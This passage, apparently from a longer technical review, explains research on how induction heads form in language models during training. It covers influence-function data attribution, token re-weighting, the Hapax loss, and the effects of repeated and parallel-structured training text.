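In web text, induction heads emerged after fewer updates when contexts were longer, whereas in the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, models took longer to learn when the lists of pairs were longer. A longer chunk of text adds distractors, but it also gives the model more tokens to predict in each update, and a larger share of those tokens complete a repeated pair. That share rises roughly fivefold when a chunk of web text grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

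The extra distance and distractors should make matching harder in text too. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the benefits of longer contexts eventually level off while this difficulty keeps growing. In further runs with 128 chunks per batch and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the longest contexts seemed to delay emergence even when it was measured in updates. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that harder matching caused the delay, or that it would appear in other settings. If it does, the formula for the emergence point will predict heads too early for long contexts, as it did for the 2022 models.

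### What the predictions depend on

The formula changes considerably with the measure. When Aoyama and colleagues used recall accuracy instead of the prefix-matching score, batch size and context size both had a stronger effect on the number of updates. For 16 chunks of 1,024 tokens, the accuracy-based formula puts the jump at about 150 million tokens instead of 46 million. Accuracy also wrongly suggested that models with a batch size of 512 had failed to learn recall, although the correct token had risen sharply in their rankings.

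For the generated sequences, logit attribution gave nearly the same boundary as the prefix-matching score but ranked the heads differently. Heads trained on the most repetition, with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, had very high prefix-matching scores but only moderate logit attribution. They attended very accurately but contributed less to the output than heads trained on less repetition.

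Measured repetition also depends on how a tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, divides words. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into several pieces, so a second mention of the name repeats several pairs even if the surrounding words are new. Tokenizers with smaller vocabularies usually split more words, which raises measured repetition. In 64-token chunks of the same web text, average reliability was 0.095 with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, 0.071 with 50,000 and 0.057 with 128,000. Aoyama and colleagues did not train models with the different tokenizers, so they couldn't tell how much these differences affect induction heads. Treating whole words as tokens might also give different results.

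The GPT-2 models all had the same peak learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the formula has no term for it. Changing the learning rate could move the emergence point even if the text, batch size and context size stayed the same.

Models whose induction heads emerged earlier were not always better. With contexts of 1,024 tokens and a fixed budget of a billion tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads emerge after fewer updates and lowered the final loss on new text. Above 64, the loss rose again, and above 128, the timing of emergence hardly changed. The final loss also followed a V-shaped curve when context size varied. Aoyama and colleagues point to a known trade-off, in which larger batches make each update more accurate but leave fewer updates for the same amount of text. Because batch size affected both emergence and final loss, these runs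 can't show whether earlier emergence itself improves a model.

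## Tracing induction heads to particular training text

Average repetition rates did not predict which real text produces induction heads, perhaps because a small part of the text contains most of the useful repetition. Another approach starts with a head that has formed and works back to the training examples that strengthened it. The most direct way would be to retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out, but even a small Pythia model trains on about a million examples in the thousand steps around when its induction heads form. Researchers instead estimate each example's effect mathematically, then retrain a few times to check the estimates.

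### Estimating the effect of one example

An influence function estimates how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss. Giving an example z a small extra weight ε moves this minimum, because z pulls the model's weights towards values that suit it while the rest of the data resists. To a first approximation, the weights move by

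−ε × H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which points in the direction where that loss rises fastest. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse makes the weights move less where the loss is steep-sided. Any quantity f that depends on the weights then changes at the rate

influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

For example, a model with a single weight w and an average loss of (w − 1)² finishes training at w = 1, where H is 2. The loss on z is (w − 3)², whose gradient at w = 1 is −4, so the influence of z on w itself is 4/2, or 2. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, counting z twice means setting ε to 0.001. The formula then predicts that w moves from 1 to 1.002, and the exact value is 1.001998.

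The formula fits real networks less well. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that it assumes a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely reach one, and the usual corrections change what the formula estimates. Removing examples one at a time can also miss effects that depend on a whole group. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models with and without the text that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked out that text. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the construction or fact. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the scores performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. Influence scores are therefore best used to choose examples for a retraining experiment.

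### From the whole model to one head

Influence studies of language models usually use the loss on some test text as f, and that loss depends on the entire model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) instead uses an f that measures a single head, and considers changes only to that head's weights. For an induction head, f is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the correct copied token on repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, f is its average attention to the preceding position. A positive score means that giving a training example more weight should strengthen the head.

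Restricting the calculation to one head greatly reduces the computation needed. For all the weights of a 14-million-parameter model, H would have about 200 trillion entries. Even for one head, Chen, Luo and Pan approximate the curvature with EK-FAC, which builds it from much smaller matrices that summarise the inputs and gradients of a group of weights. They treat the weights that determine attention, those that read content and those that write it as three separate groups, and add up the groups' scores.

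The restriction also leaves out indirect effects. Text that strengthens the previous-token head makes the induction head more useful too, but the induction head's scores don't include this effect.

### Retraining with and without the influential examples

Researchers retrained four Pythia models, saving checkpoints often. They scored every training example in a window chosen to cover the sharp rise in the induction head's score.

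| Model | Window (training steps) | Examples scored | Examples duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 |
| 70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 |
| 160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 100,000 |

The windows end earlier in larger models, which suggests that larger models formed induction heads sooner.

One experiment excluded the highest-scoring examples from the weight updates. Another added extra copies of them during the window or shortly before it. Each intervention affected about 10% of the examples in the window, except in the 160M model, where the duplicates came to 12%. The controls excluded or added the same number of random examples.

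Deleting the influential examples delayed or suppressed the induction heads, and duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. The random controls had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads when the researchers selected examples for those heads.

Models in both experiments eventually reached similar scores, so the interventions mainly changed when the heads formed, not how strong they became. However, the deletions applied only within the window, so they don't show what would happen if a model never learned from such text.

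Chen, Luo and Pan also measured the head's output in the 14M model by switching off the head and recording how far the logit of the correct token fell on a copying task. This measure ranked the interventions in the same order as the prefix-matching score. They varied the length of the repeated block in their test sequences between 8 and 20 tokens, which guards against the positional shortcut.

### What the influential text looks like

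The highest-scoring examples were full of long repeats. One was a colour-scheme file in XML, a format that labels data with tags, in which long coded strings recurred almost unchanged from one entry to the next. Others included code, a mathematics question written in LaTeX, database records that repeated a university's details, and a page that consisted of "Aczg" repeated many times. The researchers name LaTeX and XML as the main sources, based on inspecting these examples.

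Copying is especially useful in such text because the weights can hardly predict a random-looking string, while its second copy is almost certain to match the first. If the weights alone give the next piece of a string a probability of 0.0001, and copying raises this to a justified 0.99, the gain by the earlier formula is about 9 nats, compared with 2.8 for "Mrs Dursley". A long string offers this gain many times.

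Chen, Luo and Pan built a control set that matched the influential examples in repeated pairs and triples of tokens, unpredictability and type of source. Adding the influential examples still had a larger effect than adding the controls, so repeated pairs don't fully explain the effect. The researchers don't identify the remaining difference. It could be the distance between repeats or the reliability of repetition, since neither is on their list of matched properties.

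Training examples chosen by scoring only the head's attention were less effective than those chosen by scoring its output. This fits Bietti and colleagues' finding that training did not improve the matching steps until the output step had begun to work.

The same training text could influence several heads. In the 14M model, the three strongest induction heads shared many of their top examples, but had far fewer in common with three other heads. Adding or deleting examples selected for one induction head also changed the scores of the others. In the 160M model, the heads responded less uniformly. Some weakened while others strengthened, and one lost 0.26 of its score and stopped behaving as an induction head, as some heads did in the models Xu examined.

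Chen, Luo and Pan computed scores for two larger models, OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, but did not retrain them. The top-scoring examples included alphabetical word lists, numbered television episodes and misspelled variants of a medicine's name. Each entry in these lists repeats most of the previous one with a small change. The researchers suggest that induction heads in larger models respond to looser kinds of repetition. A few examples from a different family of models can't establish that, and nobody has tested whether this text makes the heads form sooner.

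### Strong examples and steady accumulation

In all four Pythia models, the top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. If their share is half, the average example in this group has nine times the influence of the average example outside it. Even so, two other experiments on the 14M model show that induction heads don't depend on a small number of special texts.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced the influential examples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later in training. All the replacements worked better than random ones. Influential examples were also equally common throughout the window, as expected of shuffled text, so an increase in their frequency did not cause the sudden rise in the head's score.

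The second experiment masked 95% of the examples at random, and the head's score still rose. Random masking shrinks a batch of 1,024 examples to about 51, but roughly the same proportion of them are influential, so the average update still pushes the weights in the same direction, though with more noise. Adam also rescales its updates, so a smaller batch does not lead to proportionally smaller steps. According to the formula by Aoyama and colleagues, reducing the batch size to a twentieth should only triple the number of updates before induction heads emerge.

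The concentration of influence is therefore compatible with the result of random masking. Deleting a random 10% of examples removes about 10% of the influence, while deleting the top 10% removes up to half. In either case, many weaker examples that help the head form remain. If the head needed a fixed amount of influence to form, halving the total would make formation take about twice as long. The real calculation is more complicated because some examples have negative scores, although the positive scores outweigh them overall.

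Chen, Luo and Pan describe this as steady accumulation. The model can change abruptly even when evidence arrives at a constant rate, as in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task. Highly repetitive text supplies more evidence per example, but the model doesn't need any particular example.

### Synthetic text with the same patterns

If the patterns matter more than the particular text, new text with the same patterns should also help. To test this, the researchers took the 2,000 most influential examples for the 14M model and had DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, describe their structure as templates. It found about 900 distinct templates and wrote a short program to generate text from each. The researchers added this text to the training of all four models and measured the heads at the end of the training interval.

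| Model | Synthetic examples added | Score without them | Score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The score rose by about 0.05 in every model. A higher score at one point on a rising curve can mean either that the head formed earlier or that it will end up stronger. The first is more likely, because the final scores were similar in the earlier experiments.

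Templates from the 160M model's own influential text raised its score by only 0.013. Chen, Luo and Pan take the success of the smaller model's templates as evidence that the same patterns matter in models of every size, and that a small model can help choose training data for a larger one. Both conclusions rest on one comparison, and neither explains why the 160M model's own templates did worse.

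In the 14M model, up to 50,000 synthetic examples worked better than the same number of influential natural ones, but at 100,000 natural text worked better. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety, since 900 templates then have to supply more than 100 examples each. Spreading natural examples over 500 steps was also more effective than inserting them all at once. With synthetic examples, the better schedule depended on how many they added. The additions had no noticeable effect on the loss on Wikipedia text or on a test of factual knowledge. (Simpler, hand-designed snippets can also teach copying.)

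### The measure of in-context learning that changed

Chen, Luo and Pan report that in-context learning improved when they strengthened induction heads and worsened when they held them back. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the average loss on the first 50 tokens in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This measure is close to the one Olsson and colleagues used and does not involve few-shot tasks.

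The researchers describe the result as direct causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, although they accept that hidden confounders remain possible. The experiment shows that the selected text affects both induction heads and in-context learning. But highly repetitive text could also train other parts of the model to use the context, so the heads may not account for the whole change in in-context learning. Switching off the heads in the retrained models and measuring the loss again would help show how much of the change depends on them.

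### Changing the weight of individual tokens

Many tokens on an influential page have nothing to do with copying, so Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the importance of individual tokens. Their model had 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no feed-forward layers.

They first estimated how each token affects the model's internal structure using susceptibility, a measure that Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Structural Inference*. The method freezes everything in a trained model except one head and makes many small random changes to that head's weights, favouring those that keep the overall loss low. It then checks whether the loss on a particular token rises and falls with the overall loss. If changes that damage the model's general performance also make this token harder to predict, the head supports predicting it. Repeating this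 for every head gives each token 16 numbers.

One broad pattern accounts for about 96% of the variation in these numbers. The second accounts for only about 2%, but it separates the induction circuit from the rest of the model. The tokens that stood out most on this second pattern were pieces of rare terms, such as the name of an enzyme in a biology abstract, and they stood out only from the second mention onwards. Baker and colleagues likewise count a repeated pair of tokens as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general, which excludes most pairs the model can already predict well from its weights.

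Wang and Murfet gave every token a value on this second pattern. They then trained new models, multiplying each token's loss by a weight that depended on its value. Tokens with values below −2, which were the most closely tied to the induction circuit, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens above 0 kept the ordinary weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. A token with a value of −1, for example, had a weight of 0.5 when the weight below −2 was 0, and 2.5 when it was 4. The text did not change, so every repetition was still in the models' input.

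They trained four models in each setting. With a token weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads formed earlier than usual and reached higher prefix-matching scores. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads showed a similar pattern.

The experiment can't rule out that down-weighting only caused a long delay, although the paper's conclusion states that it prevented the circuit entirely. Training stopped at around 20,000 steps, and *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuit forms in the original model during two stages that end at steps 9,000 and 17,500. To save computing time, Wang and Murfet also measured only enough text for about 4,000 steps and reused it, so the models saw the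 same text about five times.

The weighting was not perfectly selective either. The second pattern contrasts repeated pairs with word endings, and the models with a weight of 0 also responded differently to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. None of the four settings removed an equal number of unrelated tokens. In the runs the researchers compared, ordinary weights gave the lowest loss on the original text, so stronger induction heads did not make a better model overall.

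Deleting influential examples only delayed induction heads in the Pythia models, while Wang and Murfet prevented them, at least for the length of training, by down-weighting tokens. One likely reason is that the remaining 90% of examples still rewarded copying, whereas down-weighting reduced that reward in every text throughout training. The models also differed greatly in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

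The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, so the method in its present form is impractical for large models. Masking every token that the model could copy from its context does not require these measurements.

### Early and late exposure to repetition

Chen, Luo and Pan scored examples only around the time the heads formed, because scoring all of training would have taken too much compute. Their scores can't show whether the same text has a different effect much earlier or later. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead measured influence at many points in training. At each checkpoint, they made small random changes to the weights and recorded whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. If they do, learning to predict one token should help predict the other. This method doesn't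 require inverting H, and the model doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss.

In the public checkpoints of Pythia-14M, the influence between tokens that completed a repeated pair began to grow as early as step 128, kept growing for about 30,000 steps, and then declined. The early signal may not come from an induction circuit, because repeated tokens in real text may have other things in common.

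Lee and colleagues then trained their own Pythia-14M and tested it on random sequences shown twice. No two sequences shared any tokens, so they had only the repetition in common. Influence between the repeated halves of different sequences rose suddenly, just after the induction heads' scores began to rise. Influence involving the first halves did not change. The model had evidently come to use the same circuit to copy different sequences.

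One experiment tested whether timing matters by quadrupling the loss on tokens that completed a repeated pair, for 500 steps at a time, in a 3-million-parameter model. Without intervention, induction heads formed around step 7,000.

| Steps with extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | later formation, or no stable heads |
| 2,000–2,500 | little change in timing |
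| 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | faster formation, as early as step 5,000 |

Extra weight on repetition can therefore hold back induction heads if it ends before the model can make use of it. Wang and Murfet applied the same weight of 4 from the start and induction heads formed faster, but they kept the weight in place throughout, including the period when it helps. They also chose their tokens differently. Chen, Luo and Pan found that influential examples from any part of the window worked equally well. This doesn't conflict with the result from Lee and colleagues, who varied when the model learned from the text, because Chen, Luo and Pan moved examples from different periods into the same 100 steps.

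The evidence on timing is limited because all the runs used the same random initialization and data order. Other initializations could shift the period in which extra repetition helps.

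## Training with the copying signal removed or degraded

Wang and Murfet needed compute-intensive measurements of a trained model to choose which tokens to down-weight. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, used a rule that needs only the text. Their method, Hapax, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It omits from the loss every token that completes a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the same context. These tokens stay in the input, so the model can still attend to them.

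### Which tokens the loss ignores

Take the sentence "Mrs Dursley met Mrs Potter and Mrs Dursley left", and treat each word as one token.

| Token | Pair it completes | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Dursley | Mrs Dursley | yes |
| met | Dursley met | yes |
| Mrs | met Mrs | yes |
| Potter | Mrs Potter | yes |
| and | Potter and | yes |
| Mrs | and Mrs | yes |
| Dursley | Mrs Dursley, for the second time | no |
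| left | Dursley left | yes |

Only the second "Dursley" drops out. "Mrs" also recurs, but each time after a different word, so an induction head could not have predicted it.

The rule removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. "Potter" still counts toward the loss, and a model that copies would predict "Dursley" there. Whenever a token recurs and the next token counts, that next token has never followed it before in this context. Repetition reliability is therefore zero among the tokens that count, and copying is always wrong there. Setting q to 0 in the formula for the gain from copying leaves −ln(1 − p), which is now the gain from ruling out the earlier successor. If the weights alone give that successor a probability p of 0.3, avoiding it saves about 0.36 nats. The gain grows with p, so Hapax trains a model to avoid repeating pairs, especially predictable ones.

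### Copying almost disappears at first

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile, using Pythia's settings and the same random initialization for both. The Hapax loss excluded 13.2 billion tokens, or 31.7%. Losing that much training signal might weaken copying by itself, so they also trained a control model for 5,000 steps, whose loss excluded the same number of tokens in each context, chosen at random.

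The copying test shows the model 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and asks for the last one.

| Model at step 5,000 | Copying accuracy | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Hapax | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The choice of tokens therefore matters far more than their number. The Hapax model's high loss comes mainly from repeats that it fails to predict. Its loss was lower than the ordinary model's at the positions checked where copying could not predict the token.

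Şahin and colleagues report that by the end of training, the Hapax model's copying accuracy was 66% below the ordinary model's. If the ordinary model stayed near 94%, the Hapax model reached about 30%, more than double its score at step 5,000. Its copying of random tokens was evidently still improving slowly.

On Wikipedia passages shown twice, the Hapax model's accuracy rose briefly and then fell. The formula above suggests why the two tests differ. The weights give a random pair almost no probability, so avoiding it brings almost no benefit, whereas ordinary text contains many predictable pairs.

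Fewer heads developed strong prefix matching in the Hapax model. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point, and they did so abruptly. In the Hapax model, one head did, after its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Two more pairs of runs with different random starts gave similar counts, with 8 and 9 heads in the ordinary models and 1 and 2 in the Hapax models.

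Many of the remaining heads attended to the right token without promoting it. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model, six lowered the probability of the token that copying would predict, so they are not induction heads by the usual definition. In the ordinary model, two of the top ten lowered it.

A stricter version of Hapax also ignores near-repeats. A model can get some copying practice from tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space, which are different tokens with similar vectors (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means the same direction). The stricter version ignores a token if both members of its pair have a similarity above 0.3 to the members of an earlier pair. This excluded 52.5% of all tokens and reduced copying accuracy by 89%. Near-repeats may therefore supply part of the copying signal that the original version leaves behind,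 but the researchers did not run a control that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random.

### Why some prefix matching survives

A model needs previous-token heads for more than induction, for example to join the pieces of a word that the tokenizer has split. Once these heads exist, heads in later layers can match on the information they provide, even if copying never lowers the loss.

Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer from the ordinary model at step 5,000, when the layer already contained a previous-token head, and inserted it into the same model before any training. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that matched best were among the top five in the fully trained ordinary model, and two of the Hapax model's final top three also improved. Some heads apparently start with random weights that happen to favour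 matching, but the effect is small and can't account for a score above 0.8.

The Hapax loss may also encourage prefix matching, which a model needs to find the token that followed last time and avoid predicting it. The six suppressing heads fit this explanation, though the experiments do not test it.

Attempts to suppress the heads directly, while leaving the reward for copying in place, failed. When Şahin and colleagues added a penalty on prefix-matching attention to the loss, the scores fell, but the model still copied by attending one position away from the usual place. In a 160-million-parameter model, they reset every head whose score passed 0.3, and the model ended up with about three times as many heads above 0.25 as an ordinary model. A model with a low prefix-matching score may therefore still copy, and models tend to learn to copy as long as the data rewards it.

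### Tasks whose answers are not in the context

Yin and Steinhardt found that large models hardly need their induction heads for few-shot tasks by the end of training. The heads might still be necessary earlier. They also found that many function-vector heads first behaved like induction heads. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might help models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism, and that removing induction heads during training would test this.

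Hapax comes close to that test. Şahin and colleagues gave their models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries. In some tasks, many questions share an answer, so the right answer may appear among the examples by chance and a model can copy it. They therefore ran each task twice, the second time with examples that never contained the right answer.

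| Tasks (number) | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
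| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary one overall and began to improve at about the same point in training. These abilities therefore do not require strong induction heads that form abruptly.

Hapax's advantage in the last column is harder to interpret. One task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative. When the examples never show the right label, they all show the wrong one, which gives an unfair advantage to a model that avoids repetition. The ordinary model was correct only 2.7% of the time in this setting, presumably because it copied. A Hapax model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 86.7%, but only 28.8% when the right label could appear in the examples. It had apparently learned to avoid labels it had already seen.

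The tasks on word forms, word meanings and translation give a cleaner comparison, because the right answer almost never appears among the examples. The Hapax model averaged 17.3% on these 12 tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 13.0%. Avoiding repetition could still help on these tasks by keeping the model from giving an earlier example's answer.

The stricter version did worse, scoring 10.9% on the standard tasks and 12.8% with answers excluded. It still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, almost the same as the ordinary model's 29.6%. Training ignored over half the tokens, so the decline could come from weaker copying or from less training.

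As expected, the Hapax model did much worse than the ordinary model on tasks that require picking out a word from the input. When asked for the first of three listed words, it was right 19.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) may explain why translation can survive a loss of literal copying. It describes a second kind of head, the concept induction head, which attends to the end of a multi-token word and carries the meaning of the whole word. In Llama-2-7B, disabling these heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens harmed copying but not the other tasks. With 32 of those heads disabled, the model began to paraphrase sentences it had been asked to repeat. The separation was less clear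 in Pythia-6.9B, which is closer in design to the Hapax models, but Şahin and colleagues found that concept induction heads were about as strong in their Hapax model as in the ordinary one, and that function-vector heads also developed.

These results rule out a strong form of the stepping-stone idea, in which function-vector heads can't develop until induction heads have formed abruptly. They don't rule out a weaker form, in which weak induction heads are enough, because the Hapax models retained some prefix matching. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appear in ordinary Pythia models, so the effect on their later growth is unknown. Accuracy on many tasks was low in both models, so small differences in ability would be hard to detect.

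### Two meanings of in-context learning

The dispute began when Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. By in-context learning they meant predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, rather than learning a task from a few examples. Their evidence was strongest for small models without feed-forward layers, where disabling the induction heads removed almost all of this improvement in prediction. For large models they had only correlations, which could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine the work of several layers.

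Models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones largely because of literal repeats. Later tokens have more earlier pairs to repeat, so a model that learns to copy improves most on them. In their additional runs, Şahin and colleagues saw the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token rise abruptly to about 0.45 nats in ordinary models. In Hapax models it stayed near zero and then became negative. When they measured only positions that copying could not predict, neither kind of model showed a sudden jump, and the Hapax models did about as well as the ordinary ones.

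Interventions on the same heads can therefore appear to support opposite conclusions.

| Intervention | Improvement along a text | Few-shot tasks with new answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Luo and Pan: add or delete text that strengthens induction heads | rises and falls with the heads | not tested |
| Yin and Steinhardt: disable induction heads in trained models above 1 billion parameters, sparing function-vector heads | suffers more than from disabling function-vector heads | little change beyond disabling random heads |
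| Şahin and colleagues: ignore repeated pairs in the loss | becomes negative | about the same overall |

The attribution study found that induction heads and in-context learning rise together, but it used the measure of in-context learning most sensitive to copying, so its finding does not conflict with few-shot learning surviving under Hapax.

Model size accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Chen, Luo and Pan used small models, where induction heads matter more for few-shot tasks. Yet in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, disabling induction heads had no more effect than disabling random heads on how much predictions improved over the course of a text. This adds to the suspicion that the repetitive text also affected other parts of the model. The comparison is imperfect because Yin and Steinhardt left active some heads that do both jobs, and measured this improvement only in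 fully trained models.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. Induction heads contribute much of the benefit a model gets from literal repetition, which is very common in ordinary text. For few-shot tasks with new answers, models above a billion parameters seem to rely mainly on other heads.

### Phrases that share a template

If few-shot learning doesn't require exact repeats, models must learn it from some other property of text. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that they learn it from pairs of phrases in the same context that follow a similar template. In one example, a text mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "Infant mortality in 2013". A model can learn from the first phrase that the second is likely to end with a year, but it can't copy the year because the two years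 differ.

To find such pairs, they trained GPT-2 for one small step on the earlier phrase and checked whether this helped it predict the last token of the later one. The strength of the pair is

ln p(last token, after the step) − ln p(last token, before the step)

They then replaced the last token of each later phrase that was strongly linked to an earlier one with a random token, and continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. They measured few-shot learning on nine tasks, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt.

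| What they corrupted | Relative loss of few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text in other ways | 17.5% |
| Parallel structures, except repeated pairs | 37.9% |
| All parallel structures | 51.1% |

After fine-tuning on 128 examples, the models could still perform the tasks about as well as models trained on randomly corrupted text. They had therefore lost some of their ability to learn from the prompt, not the knowledge that the tasks require. The loss was proportionally smaller in larger models: accuracy above chance fell from 17.3 to 5.1 percentage points in the smallest model and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest.

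This helps explain the Hapax results. "In 2013" is a new pair even if "in 2015" came earlier, so Hapax still trains the model on the year. The stricter version did more harm to few-shot learning, and it probably ignores many such tokens because years are likely to have similar vectors.

The experiment can't show that models need parallel structures to acquire few-shot learning, because GPT-2 already had the ability and the random tokens were meant to make it unlearn it. Training on corrupted text can teach a model not to rely on templates, which is different from training a model that has never seen any.

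Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on a few-shot copying task fell by 81.8% even when they left repeated pairs intact in the training data. The task also requires the model to recognise from the examples that it should copy, and they did not measure attention heads, so the fall could reflect weaker induction heads or a failure to recognise the task.

### Text repeated across the corpus

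Repeating text across a training run can weaken copying, as removing repetition from the loss does. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of which occurred once, while a small sample of text was repeated many times during training. A repeated passage might return thousands of contexts later, when the earlier copy was no longer in the model's context.

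Moderate repetition did the most harm. With 10% of the training tokens drawn from repeated text, an 800-million-parameter model performed worst when the repeated sample was 0.1% of the data, shown 100 times. It then did about as well as an ordinary model half its size or smaller. Repeating a large sample a few times did little damage, probably because the model couldn't memorise it. Repeating a tiny sample thousands of times also did little damage, because memorising it took little of the model's capacity.

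Rough arithmetic shows why training favours memorising even when it makes the model worse. Hernandez and colleagues put the loss of an 800-million-parameter model at 2.0 nats per token, and that of a model half the size at 2.2. Suppose the larger model gives up half its capacity to memorise the repeated 10% perfectly. Its average training loss is then

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, although the model now predicts all other text less well.

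Repeated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. Copying was measured by the loss on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* written out 11 times. With only 3% repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, some models copied as poorly as ordinary models a third of their size, but their loss on new text was no worse than that of a model about 13% smaller. Prefix-matching scores fell on average to the level of a model about a third smaller, although another passage in the paper says half the size. With much larger shares of repeated data, prefix matching no longer suffered more than general prediction.

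Training on repeated data made a two-layer model much worse at copying a name it had seen once. When "Dursley" appeared a second time, the ordinary model gave the final piece of the name a probability of 92%, while the model trained on repeated data gave it 10%. For the same piece in "unDursleyish", the probabilities were 68% and 0.4%. Hernandez and colleagues thought a simpler head, which links particular tokens without the two-step circuit, might have replaced the induction head. But when they traced the heads' contributions to the output, they found no clear evidence of how the circuit had failed. They report how strong the heads became but not when the heads formed.

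### Why the two kinds of repetition differ

Copying helps prediction when q, how reliably a token pair repeats, is well above p, the probability the model gives the next token from its weights alone. Repetition within a context raises q, while repetition of the same passage across the corpus raises p. Once the model has memorized a passage, the repeats within it no longer train the induction circuit.

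The lost training signal explains only part of the damage. Even if 3% of the tokens stop training the circuit, 97% remain, and Chen, Luo and Pan found that deleting a random 10% of examples had little effect on the heads. The much larger damage in these models suggests that memorising also uses capacity that copying needs, as Hernandez and colleagues propose, though they did not measure how much of the network each used.

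Repetition across the corpus is harmful only if it gives the model something to memorise. In Zucchet and colleagues' recall task, repeating a query across examples sped up learning because the query's answer changed every time. A name that appears in many different articles may give similar practice, but thousands of copies of one article do not. Removing duplicate documents should leave most of the reward for copying intact, since each remaining document keeps its internal repeats.

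## Adding copying data and training in stages

Researchers have also tried the opposite of Hapax, by training models on extra copying data or starting them from a model that can already copy. Induction heads could then form earlier, the model could reach a lower loss when it has read only a little text, or it could be more capable at the end of training. One of these benefits doesn't guarantee the others. Among the models of Aoyama and colleagues, for example, those whose induction heads formed earlier did not always have a lower final loss.

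### Copying exercises mixed into ordinary text

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests a method called Bi-Induct, which inserts short copying snippets between ordinary training texts. A forward snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A reversed snippet repeats the tokens in the opposite order, so "E D C B A" comes after "A B C D E". In a third version of the training data, each snippet's direction is random.

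At the start of training, a text has a 50% chance of coming with a snippet. The chance then falls in a straight line:

chance = 0.5 × (1 − t/T)

where t is the number of ordinary tokens read so far and T is the planned total. The researchers trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Models of the same size received the same number of updates, so all of them used the same amount of computation and the snippets took the place of some ordinary text.

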